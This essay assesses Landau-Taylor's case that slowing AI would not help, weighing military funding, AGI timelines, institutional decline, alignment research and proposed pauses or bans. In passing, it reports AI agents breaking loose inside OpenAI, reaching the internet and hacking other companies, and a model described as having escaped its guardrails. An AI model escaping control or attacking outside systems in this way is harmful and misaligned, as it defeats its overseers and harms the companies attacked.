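Landau-Taylor expects the movement to speed AI up again now that it is lobbying legislators instead of technology founders. If it convinces the American government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, he writes, the government will fund and organise the research for military purposes rather than regulate AI to a halt. He says it has done this with every powerful new technology for a hundred years. He predicts that many of the same researchers will do the work, and that Berkeley Rationalists will join military laboratories that openly pursue AGI "while mouthing platitudes about 'safety'", as they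 joined the companies.

He gives no examples of this historical pattern, and his own comparison with nuclear power complicates it. The government first developed nuclear technology for war, but environmentalists later helped hold back civilian reactors, even though nobody doubted the technology's importance. Washington can therefore build weapons with a technology while restricting its civilian use.

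A LessWrong reader called the forecast their biggest disagreement with the essay. The reader argued that military officials are more used to thinking about adversaries and security than technology founders are, have no culture of "move fast and break things", and are less likely to welcome machines replacing humans. The reader wished the movement had taken its message to these officials ten years earlier, but conceded that the outcome was not obvious. They were right to concede this, because people trained to think about adversaries will also worry that an adversary might get AGI first.

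Another reader said that safety research received about $0.1 billion a year and AI capabilities about $200 billion. The reader argued that a government that cared much more about both could therefore multiply safety spending many times over, while capabilities spending had little room to grow. The claim about capabilities spending looks wrong, because another LessWrong comment puts yearly investment in AI above $600 billion, with safety spending still below $0.2 billion. A larger safety budget would also help only if there were good research to spend it on.

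### Washington in 2025 and 2026

The American military has embraced AI, though so far mostly as a customer. In November 2024, two months before the essay, Anthropic joined with Amazon and the defence contractor Palantir to supply Claude to intelligence and defence agencies. In June 2025 it launched versions of Claude for national security work. Anthropic and OpenAI also won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each, Anthropic's being to "prototype frontier AI capabilities". The maximum value of each contract is 0.1% of the $200 billion in the LessWrong reader's estimate. Both companies still own their models and direct the research.

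Safety advocacy probably did little to bring about these contracts. The companies had built a product that the military wanted, and Donald Trump's White House, which was attacking effective altruists for promoting "doom", was unlikely to have been persuaded by their arguments. Rivalry with China also played a part, and the movement's ideas do appear in arguments about that rivalry. In a leaked memo, Dario Amodei opposed selling advanced chips to China because AI was likely to be the most powerful technology in the world and could give authoritarian governments military dominance. An American general could draw from that premise the conclusion that Landau-Taylor fears.

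The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly fits his forecast. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, arguing that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. As Landau-Taylor would expect, the military wanted the technology on its own terms. But he also expected safety-minded researchers to go along while offering platitudes, and their company instead fought the government in court.

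Congress has moved in a direction he did not predict. In 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, cited an OpenAI model that had "escaped its guardrails" in an incident involving the company Hugging Face, and weak guardrails on two Anthropic models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further by outlawing superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at all the major Western labs, had asked the government to help them pace AI progress.

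Safety advocates had spent years preparing legislators for such proposals, but Lieu pointed to actual failures by AI companies. Concern about China limits how far many legislators will go. Mowshowitz also quotes Senator Warner, who said that America "does need to win the AI race" but could not do it with "no guardrails at all". Introducing a bill is easy, and neither the kill switch bill nor the ban had become law by early December 2026, so Landau-Taylor may still be right about what the government does once it takes the danger seriously.

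Some of the movement's own writers have imagined something close to his forecast. In a September 2026 article in Reason, Matthew Petti describes *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known figures in AI safety. In the happier one, the American government forces all the AI labs to consolidate under presidential control, then pushes China to accept international control of advanced computers. Like Landau-Taylor, Petti thinks the movement defeats its own purpose, but for a different reason. He thinks it will leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of the knowledge and tools to defend itself. This could happen even if the movement slowed AI down.

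## His claim that slowing AI would not help

In the third step of his argument, Landau-Taylor claims that buying time would do no good. He relies on four premises: slowing AI is the only policy the movement agrees on, nobody can say when AGI will arrive, American institutions are getting worse, and the movement would handle AI no better than anyone else. If all four hold, a delay may just put less capable people in charge when AGI arrives.

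### What the movement asks for

Landau-Taylor says members of the AI safety movement disagree about almost every specific proposal. Some want laws that require AI models to meet safety benchmarks. Others call this "safetywashing", because passing the tests would suggest that current techniques are good enough for superintelligence. Some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others want conciliation and a treaty with monitoring. He says they still share a wish to slow AI down somehow, but cannot explain why going slower would lead to more care.

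The LessWrong reader who said that most policy organisations were not working towards a pause added that these organisations hope their other goals will be useful whenever AGI arrives. If so, the argument about buying time does not apply to much of the movement's work in Washington. For example, whether a rule that makes companies publish their safety tests succeeds does not depend on whether it delays AI. The argument does apply to PauseAI and to Yudkowsky, who openly want AI development to stop.

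### Whether anyone can say when AGI will come

Under the heading "There is No Reason to Think Superintelligence is Coming Soon", Landau-Taylor makes the weaker claim that the kind of intuition behind AGI forecasts has not predicted past breakthroughs. He argues that giving a probability distribution instead of a date does not help, because the distribution needs reasons behind it too. He also says the movement's sharpest thinkers avoid firm dates and leave confident predictions to their followers, much as the Apostles would not say when Christ would return.

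All this supports the view that nobody knows when AGI will come. That means it might come soon, and even a modest chance of that is a reason to prepare. One LessWrong reader pointed out that defences against asteroids are worth building even if no known asteroid is due to hit within the year. Another agreed that people overrate the arguments for AGI arriving early, but still thought an early arrival likely enough to act on.

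Landau-Taylor also expects that creating much more intelligent humans would take a century or several centuries, though in the same sentence he denies that anyone has firm ground for predicting a breakthrough. One reader could see no method that would produce such a figure and offered to bet against it. Another defended him, saying that his view of timelines was close to Yudkowsky's, but wished he had said more about what to do when approaching a cliff at an unknown distance.

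Later events have weakened Landau-Taylor's claim that slowing AI would not help. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents learned to automate software tasks that take hours. By March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In May agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet, and by July they were hacking other companies. *The human voice* (Sloan, 2026) notes that in November Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

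In the 2025 discussion, one LessWrong reader accepted that the reasoning models of the time might lead to superhuman performance, but perhaps only on tasks that were short, easy to check and required little conceptual novelty. The last limit is hard to reconcile with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Proofs are still easier to check than most things people do, so success in mathematics does not show that AI will soon surpass people at everything. But it is a reason to think so, contrary to the heading's claim that there is none.

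Forecasters still cannot name a date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasts that respond to evidence are better than the loose intuitions Landau-Taylor describes, but forecasts that move back and forth are not firm, so part of his complaint still holds.

The progress of 2026 also changes the implications of his argument. He accepts that for readers who now expect AGI soon, his view of institutions becomes a reason to hurry, so it matters a great deal whether that view is right.

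### Declining institutions and accumulating research

Landau-Taylor illustrates the decline with presidential administrations. He thinks Obama's would have handled a world-changing technology better than Biden's, and Eisenhower's would have handled it better than Obama's. He expects that in ten years Americans will look back fondly on Biden's. He offers no further evidence, saying that the decline is no longer controversial. His view rests on a theory that institutions improve in short bursts, when people invent and spread a new way of organising, and then decay slowly over a long time.

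His own examples suggest that the decline is slow. Suppose the American government lost half its competence in the 65 years or so between Eisenhower and Biden, which is a harsh assumption. At a steady rate, it would lose about 5% of what remained every five years. A five-year delay would then do little harm, which a modest benefit from some other source could outweigh.

Several LessWrong readers named such a benefit. They said he had misunderstood what the time was for, since most people who talk about buying time want it for technical research on alignment. One of them noted that technical progress tends to accumulate over any length of time, while progress in building institutions does not. This is the strongest reply to Landau-Taylor, and it also weakens his claim that nobody can judge a delay without knowing both when AGI will come and how institutions will change. His claim holds for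 things that can get worse as well as better, but if knowledge of alignment only grows, there will be more of it after a five-year delay, whenever the delay starts.

His example of AGI arriving in 2032 instead of 2027 shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a good outcome requires that researchers know how to align a superintelligence and that companies and governments use that knowledge properly. The chance of a good outcome is then the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second. The figures below are invented, and they assume a much steeper institutional decline than his examples of presidents suggest.

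| Case | Researchers know how, 2027 → 2032 | Institutions use it, 2027 → 2032 | Good outcome, 2027 → 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research advances quickly | 10% → 35% | 60% → 50% | 6% → 17.5% |
| Research stalls | 10% → 11% | 60% → 50% | 6% → 5.5% |
| Alignment is nearly solved already | 80% → 88% | 60% → 50% | 48% → 44% |

With institutions declining this fast, delay helps only if the chance that researchers know how to align a superintelligence grows by more than a fifth. So Landau-Taylor is right if research has stalled, or if the problem is so nearly solved that there is little left to gain. If institutions decline only from 60% to 57%, about the rate suggested by his examples of presidents, delay helps in all three cases.

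Members of the movement disagree about which row is most accurate. One LessWrong reader guessed that a century of work under good conditions would give a 25% chance of solving alignment. If progress came evenly, five years would add just over one percentage point. Another reader thought the field was on track to succeed within a century and had done well for its size. He or she guessed that the field's total funding over 20 years was less than one year's budget at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which is about €1.2 billion. People who are pessimistic about current research may still want a short delay, mainly because it could lead to a much longer one.

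Money cannot always make up for a lack of time. An Effective Altruism Forum writer argued that technical fields often build on subtly wrong concepts until a new generation corrects them. If alignment needs three such corrections, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it.

A stronger objection is that slowing AI may slow alignment research too. Another forum writer called the two "almost inseparable" and pointed out that researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study before GPT-3 in 2020. Until then they worked on theory, philosophical argument and occasional toy experiments. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists a related objection, that people may do safety work best just before they build the dangerous system. On that view, the best plan might be to get close to dangerous AI and then stop, which favors a late pause over an early one. *On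 restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that time would still matter if AI systems did most or all of the alignment research, because they would need enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe.

Landau-Taylor could reply that research depends on institutions too. He says that fraud and quackery are rampant in universities, and bad institutions may produce bad alignment research. But much of the work is done in nonprofits and AI companies, which won't necessarily decline as fast as the government. Still, research alone will not be enough if nobody can make reckless developers use it, and his point about institutions has some support among his critics. One LessWrong reader thought humanity would need technical progress together with agreements, surveillance and enforcement, so that nobody builds a rogue AI by accident or on purpose.

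Landau-Taylor answered the leading LessWrong comments at length on his blog in early 2025.

### Warnings, coordination and a six-week delay

Governments might also use the time to react to accidents. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Landau-Taylor's essay expected dangerous AI to do a lot of damage before it could cause extinction, and thought slower development would leave more time to learn from that damage. The events of 2026 partly support this. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI did not begin to explain what its agents had done until the end of July, and the public learned only in August that the incident was much worse than the company had first implied. Members of Congress then cited it in support of new legislation. The incident did serve as a warning, but outsiders took months to understand it. If AI had been advancing faster, the next generation of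 systems might have arrived before they understood it.

A PauseAI organiser gave a different answer to the question of what the time is for, arguing that "the real value of a Pause is the coordination we get along the way". An international treaty, the organiser reasoned, would need monitoring and enforcement, and would have to be negotiated by governments that believed it was necessary. Those governments would need the support of citizens who understood AI and could make themselves heard over corporate lobbying and political division. The organiser argued that a society that had achieved all this would be better placed to handle AI.

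That is probably true, but it assumes that such a treaty can be won and enforced, which is the hardest part. If American institutions are as weak as Landau-Taylor thinks, they are unlikely to manage it. PauseAI says it is building the necessary movement across several continents, and that this could make other efforts to govern AI significantly more likely to succeed. But PauseAI was making a case for funding, and building a movement is still far from securing a treaty.

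Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show more modest ways to use time. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that the company delayed the general release of Mythos in April and gave it first to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so they could develop and share defences against hacking. In June Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause, which Dispatches criticised as hopelessly inadequate to the danger. Defenders could use the weeks gained by the April delay to fix flaws before attackers had the same tool, which is the kind of mechanism that Landau-Taylor says nobody can describe.

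On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue, and as an experiment the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

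The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's other research continues, as does its competitors'. At three days each, it would take about 600 such delays to move AGI from 2027 to 2032. An agreement among all the leading companies could delay AGI far more than a single company can by slowing one part of its work.

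Even a few days of delay may be worth something, according to a calculation from an earlier LessWrong discussion. Someone who does alignment research for the *n* years before transformative AI arrives contributes *n* years of work. If the same person instead delayed AI by *m* years, *p* researchers would each have *m* more years, adding *m* × *p* years of work. Delay is better when *m* × *p* is greater than *n*. With five years to go and 300 researchers, one commenter's guess at the size of the field, the break-even delay is about six days. By the same calculation, Anthropic's delay adds about two years of one researcher's work. But the commenter also guessed that 30,000 people were advancing AI's capabilities, which would make efforts to buy time 100 times less efficient, on average, than alignment research.

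### Whether the movement deserves special trust

Landau-Taylor also considers the argument that delay would give the movement time to gain power, which it would then use unusually well. He rejects this partly because of the movement's record with OpenAI and the other labs, and partly because he doesn't think its members are especially wise or good.

The Rationalists once thought they would have such a claim. They founded the Center for Applied Rationality to develop mental techniques that would make people far more competent in every part of life, and hoped to spread them to the public. By Landau-Taylor's account, the training did not achieve this, and the movement had given up the idea by about 2017. He credits its members with changing their minds in response to the evidence. He was an active member for most of that period, so his account is useful but not neutral.

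Effective altruists believed they were unusually willing to work for everyone's benefit, until the police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022 for one of the largest financial frauds in history. Landau-Taylor says the arrest destroyed their image of themselves as morally superior and left them with a healthier one, similar to that of any other political faction. The fraud showed that sharing the movement's ideals did not guarantee honesty, and that its members could not reliably spot a crook among their major donors, though one person's fraud is weak evidence about the character of thousands of others.

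Williams gives a newer reason for distrust. He says effective altruism is too open to handing the future to AI, and he wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. This is a more serious charge than incompetence, since a movement with the wrong goals could do more harm if it were competent.

Still, the case for delay does not depend on trusting the movement. If the purpose of delay is to allow more alignment research, any competent researcher can use the time, and a government can enforce a pause without putting effective altruists in charge. Landau-Taylor's objection works against people who want the movement to steer AI, but most of his LessWrong critics were defending the research.

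### Yudkowsky's ban

Landau-Taylor has an odd respect for the most extreme plan, Yudkowsky's proposal to halt AI development until much more intelligent humans can resume it. He calls the argument for it "locally valid" because researchers who never made a fatal mistake would improve the odds. He thinks an ordinary delay, by contrast, would leave the same sort of people doing the same work, possibly for the military.

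He rejects the plan because governments would have to control powerful computers everywhere for decades. Even on wildly optimistic assumptions, he estimates, the technology would take 25 years to develop, and the enhanced children would need another 25 to grow up and start their careers. As programmers found ways to do more with less hardware, the authorities would have to restrict weaker and weaker machines, and eventually seize computers that had once been legal. He also sees no reason to think greater intelligence would bring the humility and caution that Yudkowsky is counting on.

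He says that, as far as he can tell, only Yudkowsky supports this plan. That understates its appeal. Several LessWrong readers agreed that alignment was unlikely to succeed without more intelligent researchers, though one worried that such people would advance AI's capabilities even faster. Yudkowsky has since argued for a ban to a much wider public, including in a 2025 book with Nate Soares that, the magazine Arc reports, calls for a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research. Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5%, and Soares puts it above 95%.

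Landau-Taylor never considers that, at odds like these, delay is valuable in itself. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, five more years without it are five more years of life for most people, even if alignment research achieves nothing and governments get worse. Any real delay is therefore a gain on the most pessimistic version of the movement's premises, although he says its strategy fails even if all of them are true. The case for delay is much weaker for people who put the risk at a few per cent, since they must also weigh the cures and other benefits that a delay would postpone.

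### Repairing institutions instead

Landau-Taylor would rather repair institutions, so that the country has officials who understand the industries they regulate, universities free of fraud, and technology companies run by engineers who understand how their products are made. These repairs would help if AGI came soon and would still be worthwhile if it never came. A campaign against AI has no similar assurance of being worthwhile if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

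But his own objections also apply to his plan. In his theory, institutions decay after each burst of improvement, so a government repaired in the 2030s might be failing again by the time AGI arrived. He faults the movement for having no agreed policies and a poor record, but he names no policy that would produce better officials or honest universities, and nobody who has produced them. By his account, American government has been getting worse since Eisenhower, presumably despite many attempts to reform it. One LessWrong reader who agreed that institutions were dying thought most people who wanted to build new ones weren't competent enough to do it.

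Institutional repair also isn't really an alternative to delay, because training a generation of capable officials would take years. Anyone who expects AGI sooner would have to slow AI down to give the reforms time to work.
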